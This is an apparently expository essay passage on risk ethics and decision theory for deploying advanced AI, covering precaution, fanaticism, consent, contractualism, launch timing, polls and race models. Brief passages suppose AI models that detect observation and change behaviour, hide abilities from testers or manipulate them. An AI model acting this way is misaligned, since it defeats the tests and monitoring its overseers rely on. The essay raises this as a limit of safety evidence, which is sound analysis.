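Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many realistic cases don't meet. Weitzman replied within months, and later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details (Weitzman 2011).

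The published models treat human extinction as a finite loss, such as 40 years of life per person, so it doesn't make the expected loss from AI infinite. The theorem applies better to outcomes worse than extinction, where suffering has no obvious limit. A modeller who leaves these outcomes out assumes a limit without defending it. But the good outcomes may have no obvious limit either, and if the expected loss and expected gain are both infinite, the net expected value is undefined.

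Weitzman's theorem is about unlikely extremes, but ruin from AI may be likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, outcome-based goal tends to cause a catastrophe. The goal will almost always differ somewhat from what people want, and a very capable system will find extreme ways to achieve it. The paper also shows that limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. If a planned system met the conditions for catastrophe, ordinary expected value would be enough reason for its developer to reject it, even without any special attitude to risk.

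### Precaution when both options are dangerous

Supporters of the precautionary principle say that society should act against serious threats before science has established them. In its crudest form, the principle forbids anything that might cause a disaster. Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. A ban on AI could end in tyranny or leave the world without a defence against a pandemic, so the crude principle would forbid both the AI and the ban.

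Sunstein would keep a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He says decision-makers should identify the worst case under each option and try to avoid the worst of these, while considering what they would give up to do so. For AI, people must still decide which worst case is worse. Someone who fears extinction most would restrict AI, while someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse would closely examine who enforces the restrictions.

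In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues for choosing the option with the best worst case only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threats also have to be realistic. A slightly better chatbot with an unknown chance of helping terrorists might meet these conditions, as long as the existing chatbot is an acceptable alternative. Superintelligence probably doesn't, because many people would care enormously about a cure for ageing, and a world without superintelligence can't guarantee them safety.

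In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel (2015) argues for proportionality, which requires a precaution to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a merely plausible way for a deployment to cause disaster is enough to stop it, then a merely plausible way for a ban to cause disaster is enough to reject the ban. Among the precautions that pass, society should prefer the less burdensome. Proportionality therefore favours measures such as longer testing, which would rarely lead to disaster, over a permanent worldwide ban, which might. It doesn't rule out a ban if testing can't make the system safe and the ways a ban could lead to disaster turn out to be far-fetched.

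### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Expected value can seem too cautious as well as too bold. A tiny chance of ruin outweighs any ordinary benefit if the ruin is bad enough. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, it prefers that probability of a large enough prize to the sure benefit.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose someone is sure of one more happy year and can repeatedly multiply the number of years by ten, but each time the chance of getting them is multiplied by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, yet after 10,000 of them the person has about one chance in 22,000 of getting any years at all. One response is to accept the whole series, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Another is to refuse some trade that lowers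 the chance only slightly, no matter how large the prize, which they call timid. The third is to judge each trade an improvement but deny that the final result is better than the starting point, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the fanatical answer as the least bad one. He argues that people who reject it can end up basing a decision on facts about distant places or ancient history that the decision can't affect. Others prefer timidity, and some of the economic models already include a version of it. Jones's model, for example, puts a ceiling on well-being.

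People usually make this complaint against opponents of deployment. Bostrom once estimated that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future people. At that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, which would outweigh any benefit from a chatbot. But the same multiplication supports deployment if the system has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, perhaps by helping someone design a vaccine, because the expected gain is then 20 billion lives. Nobody can measure the difference between a one-in-a-million and a two-in-a-million effect on extinction, so multiplying by such a large population only magnifies a guess about which chance is larger.

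One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. That works for isolated risks, but a company could divide the launch of a superintelligence into thousands of small internal deployments, each with a risk below the threshold, even though their combined risk is large. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the whole series. Most estimates of the danger from advanced AI are not tiny anyway. No one has to be a fanatic to take a 5 percent chance of catastrophe seriously, since people insure against many smaller risks.

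### Can caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew found an alarming result when he combined risk aversion with concern for the far future. He considers four futures for humanity. In the best, ten billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the worst, they live for just as long in misery, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy. A middling future and extinction within a century fall between these. He gives the best future a probability of one in a million, the worst one in a billion, and extinction one in a thousand. He also assumes that the worst future is as bad as the best is good. He says these numbers are speculative.

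Someone can then do nothing, donate to a fund that makes a long future slightly more likely, or donate to one that works for a painless end to humanity. The first fund mostly raises the chance of the good futures, but it also slightly raises the chance of the miserable one, because a long future could go badly. Expected value favours the first fund. But if r(p) = pⁿ and n is greater than 1.5, the ranking reverses and the best choice is to hasten extinction. A person with n = 1.5 would value a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 35.

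For example, squaring turns the best future's one-in-a-million chance into a weight of one in a trillion, but it turns the worst future's one-in-a-billion chance into a weight of about two in a billion. The worst future then counts about 2,000 times as much as the best, although it is a thousand times less likely.

In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that much of our effort should go into improving the distant future, and not as a case for ending humanity. Readers can respond by rejecting Buchak's rule, or by counting goods in the good future, such as great art and science, that have no counterpart in the bad one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who fears a long, miserable future should work to prevent permanent totalitarianism and similar threats, because making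 that future decent is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction painlessly, and warn that trying might make lasting misery more likely.

The result still matters for AI, because an advocate of caution who cares about the far future can't give extra weight to the worst outcome and simply assume that it is extinction. If the possible outcomes include oppression that lasts as long as civilisation, that oppression gets the extra weight first. A safeguard that reduces the risk of extinction but increases the risk of tyranny then looks worse than it did when judged by the average.

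Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should count. He imagines a lead climber who has to decide, without consulting the seven others on the rope, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Buchak thinks a person deciding for a stranger should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Pettigrew prefers a weighted average that gives cautious people extra influence, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable citizens find the risk too great. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a different explanation of the climbing case, that people may think it wrong to expose others to serious harm without their agreement, whatever the others' general attitude to risk.

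### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All of these rules take a probability, or a range of them, as given. But the scientist who calculates a risk can make a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

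P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. That error rate isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

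Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn the entire atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton discussed the danger that summer and concluded that they needed more experiments. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

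In a report the following year, Teller and two colleagues calculated that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could produce it, so the reaction would die out. They still ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The concern continued as bombs became up to a thousand times more powerful. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion reactions and found them even less likely than Teller's team had assumed.

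The only number for the case is doubtful. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Bethe later said that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Suppose the calculated risk had been one in three million. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the calculation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening if it was. The real risk would then have been about one in 100,000, roughly 30 times the calculated figure.

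The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but nine years later American bomb designers underestimated the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. Their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were expert physicists who knew the problem was dangerous, so good intentions and high stakes don't guarantee that experts will avoid a simple omission.

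Particle physicists later had to show that their colliders wouldn't destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one team's paper on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk at no more than one in 5,000 under certain assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team changed the limit to one in 50,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 130,000 expected deaths, though this figure is based on the upper limit rather than a best guess.

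Another argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting the argument, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues take the episode as proof that experts can overlook a serious flaw in an important safety argument.

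This reasoning doesn't rule out every action. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Scientists can also reduce the chance of error by finding several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail, and by having one team look for dangers that another has missed.

AI developers will find it difficult to get independent evidence of safety. A company might point to behavioural tests, monitoring and the model's own reports as separate evidence, but all three could fail together if the model can tell when it is being observed and changes its behaviour.

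Possible errors matter most when the stated risk is very low, because the true risk can then be much higher than stated but only slightly lower. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk from a new model, but there is a 10 percent chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if so. The total risk is about 0.1 percent, a thousand times the stated figure. At a stated risk of 3 percent, the true risk could easily be higher or lower, but an error can still change a close decision. If the minister's advisers had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would average 20 percent in that case, the overall risk would be 4.7 percent, above the break-even level of 4.1 percent.

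### Risking everything, repeatedly

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, combines many of these worries in an argument against the leading AI companies. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, deciding whether to release it. He grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but far more lives are at stake, and nobody knows the probability of disaster.

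The taxi example is a poor test of whether ruin should outweigh the average, because the risk is not worth taking even on average. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death means an average loss of 146 days, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. The choice is harder if a passenger is having a heart attack and arriving sooner would raise their chance of survival by ten percentage points. Taking the risk would then save 0.1 lives on average and lose 0.04, counting all four people in the car. Someone who still refuses is giving extra weight to the crash. The dispute about AI is partly about which of these two cases it resembles, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, at least, resembles the one with the dying passenger.

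A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström thinks deserves very serious weight. But he won't declare such a risk forbidden on expected value alone, because philosophers haven't settled how to handle tiny probabilities of vast losses. He also avoids basing his argument on future generations, since a danger that could kill everyone now alive within a few years is reason enough to act. He puts the current risk from AI at 10 percent or more, so the problem of tiny probabilities hardly arises.

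The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development that person's "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2 percent in 2023, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats. Häggström, who discusses the idea, doesn't give his own figure, but he warns against applying one to each release separately. If every new model from every company were allowed to carry a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

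The risks add up like this only if each release brings a new and independent danger. A model that replaces a similar one may add almost no risk. People have survived many releases, which is weak evidence that the early ones each carried much less than a 2 percent risk. The evidence is weak because even at 2 percent each, there would be an 82 percent chance of surviving ten. Aaronson's number makes most sense as a limit on the total risk from all releases. Spread evenly over 35 releases, a total of 2 percent allows each about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

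Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment, and that their present tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers everything users will try. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide its abilities, so testers can't trust the results unless they already know the model is honest. A highly manipulative model could also influence the testers. He accepts that testing had worked so far, in that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities.

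He is right that testing can't directly establish a risk as low as one in 1,700. To be 95 percent confident of that from trials alone, a developer would need about 5,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, in conditions just like those of real use. Developers have to argue for the figure instead, and their argument can be wrong. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw has to be below 0.6 percent to keep the overall risk within one in 1,700, even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound.

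## Who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else?

Even if a launch has a favourable expected value, the developer must still justify risking other people's lives. Axios reports that Elon Musk, whose company develops AI, has put the risk of human extinction from AI as high as 20 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put it at 10 to 20 percent. The passengers in Häggström's taxi could refuse the driver's offer, but nobody has asked most of the eight billion people whom an AI catastrophe could kill.

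### When the better total seems wrong

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would stop the leak but have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or they can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and would violate his rights. About nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and the case would change completely if the repairman volunteered, which a list of outcomes and probabilities doesn't show.

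Hansson presumes that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, and asks what can override it. A larger total benefit isn't enough, because that standard would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person at risk is too strict, because it would forbid driving past a pedestrian who gains nothing from the trip. So Hansson looks at whole systems of risk-taking. People may drive near one another because each of them is allowed to drive. Similarly, it can be acceptable for people to breathe fumes from a factory whose products they never buy, if others breathe fumes for their benefit.

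His final rule is that the system must benefit each person at risk and be equitable. Without the equity condition, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Frontier AI fits this rule badly. A farmer in Malawi lives with any risk that a Californian company creates, but she creates no comparable risk for the company. To make the exchange fair, the company would have to give her enough of the benefits. Cheap medical advice might be enough for today's chatbots, whose risks are fairly small. Nobody has settled how large her share would have to be for superintelligence.

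### Does everyone have to agree?

Hansson argues that requiring everyone's consent instead would create "a society of stalemates," because each person would have a veto. One resident could stop all the driving in a town, and another could stop her neighbours from burning coal.

This is a good objection to requiring consent for everyday risks, which are small and extremely numerous. It's a weaker objection to requiring consent for a launch of superintelligence, which might involve only a few major decisions. People could demand a say in those without giving up everyday activities like driving. Everyday risks also leave survivors, who can lower the speed limit and compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that people often treat compensation as part of what makes such activities permissible. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay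 or receive it, so any compensation would have to come before the launch.

A universal and irreversible risk therefore calls for much wider agreement than driving does, but it can't require unanimity. Infants can't consent, and a veto can also harm people. Someone dying of cancer may want a launch this year, and under a unanimity rule any one of her neighbours could prevent it. Hansson acknowledges that consent gives little guidance when every option is risky and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer.

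The two sides' complaints aren't quite equal, though. The right Hansson describes protects people from risks that others create, and the cancer patient's neighbours didn't cause her illness. Her right to accept dangerous surgery for herself doesn't let her accept it for everyone else in the hospital. But a government that enforces a ban is stopping people who might have saved her, so it owes her a justification.

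The many options between unanimity and a decision by one company include a vote in parliament and a treaty. Democracies go to war and build nuclear power stations without everyone's agreement, partly because voters can remove the government afterwards. Voters couldn't do that after an AI launch that killed them, so their agreement beforehand matters more. A vote in another country's parliament also wouldn't represent a farmer in Malawi.

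Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two answers. John Rawls thought that people with no idea of the probabilities would choose to make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would choose the highest expected value. For AI, this is the same disagreement as before about whether to avoid ruin or maximize the average outcome, so asking what people would hypothetically agree to can't settle it.

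### What could each person accept beforehand?

Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, requires an action to be justifiable to each person separately. Many small benefits to different people can't add up to outweigh one person's death. Johann Frick has extended the theory to risk, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

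- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors know.

Frick takes the ex ante view, which compares what each child can expect before the vaccination. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child and the first only 8. Doctors who choose the second can tell each family that they did what was best for that child. They couldn't say this to the 1,000 families whose children would die with the third vaccine, so Frick rejects it, although about as many children would die with the second.

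The rival ex post view is that a policy should be judged by the strongest complaint anyone will have afterwards. It supports the first vaccine, because some children will almost certainly die with the second. But it has an odd implication for extinction. If eight billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, some will almost certainly die and have a complaint. If they all share a single one-in-a-million risk, almost certainly no one will die. On the ex post view, the separate risks would therefore be harder to justify, though each person's risk is the same and only the shared risk could end humanity.

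On Frick's view, a launch that improved everyone's prospects could be justified to everyone, even if it might kill them all. But a launch that improved most people's prospects and worsened those of a minority that the AI's owners planned to persecute would resemble the third vaccine. The minority's complaint would carry the same weight no matter how many other people gained. An even stronger individual complaint might still outweigh it, perhaps that of a patient who would die without the launch.

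Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much importance to whether anyone knows who the victims are. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot one hostage dead or injure the other 25, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta would die, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills one of them and 9.52 if he injures 25, so Frick's view permits the killing. Rüger finds it absurd that painting the boxes should change the answer. It would be just as strange to permit an AI that is likely to serve a persecutor because nobody yet knows which group he will persecute.

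Frick's test also requires people to agree on the probabilities. The doctors know the odds for their vaccines, but AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of thousands. A developer that tells people a launch is in their interest is therefore asking them to rely on its own estimate.

### Why the old and the young should want different dates

People's interests differ even if they agree on the odds. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and ill may not survive a delay. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

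Applying his timing model to individuals shows how much their preferred launch dates can differ. Suppose that the risk of a fatal launch is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that people care only about how long they live. An 80-year-old with a 6 percent chance of dying each year should accept any risk below about 36 percent, so she should want to launch immediately. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. At death rates typical of rich countries, she should prefer to wait about 25 years, until the risk is below 2 percent. If she expected life after a launch to be much better, she would want to launch sooner.

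Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. The old, the ill and the poor gain most from an early launch, so giving them extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. This includes the poor even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average.

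The result depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are badly off when they have few years left, the old get extra weight. But on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune and living much longer adds little. The young then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of years that the old have already had, and the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks long lives seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

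His argument gives priority to people who would be worst off without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead prioritise whoever ends up worst off. A failed launch would kill every small child in the world, and few people are worse off than someone who dies at three. Disease would also kill children during a delay, but far fewer. This version of prioritarianism could easily favour waiting.

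The case for the poor also assumes that they would share in the success. Bostrom recognises that participants in a successful launch might receive disproportionate profits and glory, but leaves such questions out of his paper. Someone the new medicine never reached would face the same risk of death as everyone else and might gain nothing, in which case no risk would be worth taking for her.

### Who suffers if the owners abuse the AI?

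Extinction would harm everyone, including the executives who decided to launch the AI, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid it. They have no such reason to avoid an abusive outcome if they expect to be the ones in control.

The average value of abuse in the minister's table was −200, but for the people in charge it might be as good as success. If they value both abuse and capture at +100, deploying is worth 95 − 50 = +45 to them, compared with −5 for people on average. They should favour deployment until the risk of catastrophe reaches 8.6 percent, about twice the break-even risk for everyone together. A similar conflict arises in Bostrom's model. If there is a 20 percent chance of a regime as bad as success is good, the regime's future victims should accept up to a 57 percent risk of universal death. Its future rulers should favour launching even when that risk is 80 percent, since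 their own regime would then be the only other possible outcome of launching.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. At an AI company, the people who decide are also among those who would benefit most. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's planned sale of shares could value the company at $2 trillion. Most other people bear the risk and may receive some of the benefits, but have no part in the decision.

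Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincerely worried about AI but argues that his proposals for slowing it down all benefit Anthropic. He particularly doubts the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He points out that bank supervisors work in banks because the government requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the companies' own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Good intentions don't remove this conflict of interest. A decision-maker who answered to the people at risk would reduce it, though a government that wanted the AI for itself would have the same conflict.

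### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls in 2026 found considerable unease about AI in the United States. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and that more were concerned than excited. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In that poll, 27 percent said human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Some may have called extinction likely without much thought, and others may believe it but see nothing that a politician could do.

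The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent of US adults want an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions. Waiting for proof of safety is also easy to support if the question doesn't mention what people might lose by waiting.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 933 people. Half wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of 33 percent for the 20 extra years alone. Four-fifths of respondents would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. In Bostrom's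 basic model, the ten-year delay does more harm than good, because 22 percent of people now alive would die during it, while the risk of catastrophe would fall by only 4.5 percentage points.

Respondents may reasonably have refused the risk because they care about their grandchildren and humanity's survival, which the model leaves out, or because they doubt that AI would save those 22 percent. Many people also find small probabilities hard to judge, and some of those who refused a 1 percent risk might have refused 0.01 percent too. So the survey is better evidence of the direction of people's preferences than of the exact risk they would accept.

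Noetel also reports that 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. But airline passengers choose to fly, whereas people generally can't choose whether to face the risk of an AI catastrophe.

These polls are good evidence against any developer's claim that the public has accepted its gamble, and they give elected governments a reason to regulate. But they aren't consent, because nine hundred Australians can't consent for the rest of Australia, let alone for Nigeria. Even a majority in favour of a launch wouldn't be entitled to put a minority at the mercy of a tyrant. A majority against a launch also doesn't show that waiting is safer, since that depends on facts that most respondents have had no reason to study.

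### Letting citizens set the price

Governments already use people's own choices to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists study what people will pay for smoke alarms, for example, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If people will each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, an amount called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range starting at about $7 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want governments to apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

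Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or about five-ninths of the world's population. The programme would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the cost under assumptions they find more realistic.

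Shulman and Thornley prefer this method to a policy based on the enormous value of future generations, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Voters wouldn't tolerate such a policy for long, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing it on them. If citizens care about the distant future, the government can also count what they would pay to protect it. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

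The proposal covers how much a government should spend to reduce risks, but it doesn't settle whether a company may create them. Most of the $400 billion would go towards preventing pandemics, with perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The main calculation counts only American deaths, although Shulman and Thornley consider foreign lives a further reason to act. The calculation also leaves out the harm from a dictatorship that kills few people.

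We can also use their figures to price the risk of a deployment. If a new system added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of global catastrophe, the expected American deaths would be valued at $1.27 trillion, or about $3,850 per American. Hansson's rule would require the benefits to reach each of those people, not just exceed the total. Paying everyone in the world $3,850 would cost about $31 trillion, more than 15 times Anthropic's possible value.

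The calculation fails for larger risks. At $7 million per life, the price of a 10 percent chance of death is $700,000, but many people who would take a slightly dangerous job for extra pay would refuse that offer. How much people will pay to avoid a danger also depends on how much money they have. If a company based compensation on that amount, it could buy the acceptance of the farmer in Malawi for a tiny fraction of what it would owe a Californian, though both would die in the same catastrophe.

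## Why might developers deploy when holding back is better for all?

A developer can believe that everyone would be better off if a system were held back and still deploy it, because it expects a rival to deploy if it doesn't. Economists and philosophers study such situations with game theory, which analyzes choices whose results depend on what others do. Some of their models predict a race in which any developer that quits alone ends up worse off, while others predict that fear of catastrophe will make even selfish rivals stop. Developers who care only about the common good can also deploy too readily, because the most optimistic of them may act alone.

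### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the basic model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

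Suppose that n teams choose the same safety level and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Here μ is how widely capability varies between teams, e is how much a team minds losing, and s is the safety level a team chooses, which can't go above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk is zero.

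The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For those two less hostile teams, this knowledge raises the risk from zero to 42 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

### How the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two rivals are deciding when to deploy an AI so powerful that whoever deploys it first will dominate the other. The AI is worth V if it works safely, which has probability π, and deploying it requires an investment of I. If it fails, each side loses D. In Tan's main case, the side that comes second gets none of the benefits, so the payoffs are:

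Leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the expected loss from it, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

A planner acting for both sides would add the payoffs instead of subtracting them. The planner would deploy only if:

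πV > I + 2(1 − π)D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 10 and the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable the AI must be for each condition to hold.

| Condition | Value needed if D is 1,000 | Value needed if D is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 11 | 11 |
| The leader expects to gain | 122 | 1,122 |
| The two sides together expect to gain | 233 | 2,233 |

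Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region", because a player there deploys despite expecting a loss. If the AI is worth 50 and D is 1,000, the leader expects −65 and the follower −100, while both would get 0 if nobody deployed. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Even a leader that expects to gain may deploy too early, since it ignores the other side's losses. If the two players are companies, a planner acting for everyone would also have to count the gains and losses of people outside those companies.

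A side that believes its rival is careless has even more reason to deploy first. Suppose it thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 percent. Deploying first then seems to cut the chance of losing 1,000 by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example it is larger than the investment, so this side would deploy even a worthless AI to get there before its rival. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

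All of this depends on the follower's payoff, which is calculated on the assumption that the other side deploys. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way. But suppose the rival might also wait, and deploys with probability q. Waiting is then worth −100q in the example, so deploying, which is worth −65, is better only if q is above 65 percent. If D is 10,000, q has to be above 96.5 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore does discourage deployment, unless the rival is practically certain to deploy.

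Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either. The value of waiting is therefore about zero, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. AI rivals would be in the same position if each could trust the other to wait. They would also gain from waiting, because in Tan's model the AI is more likely to be safe when more time is spent on safety research.

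### When selfish states would rather pause

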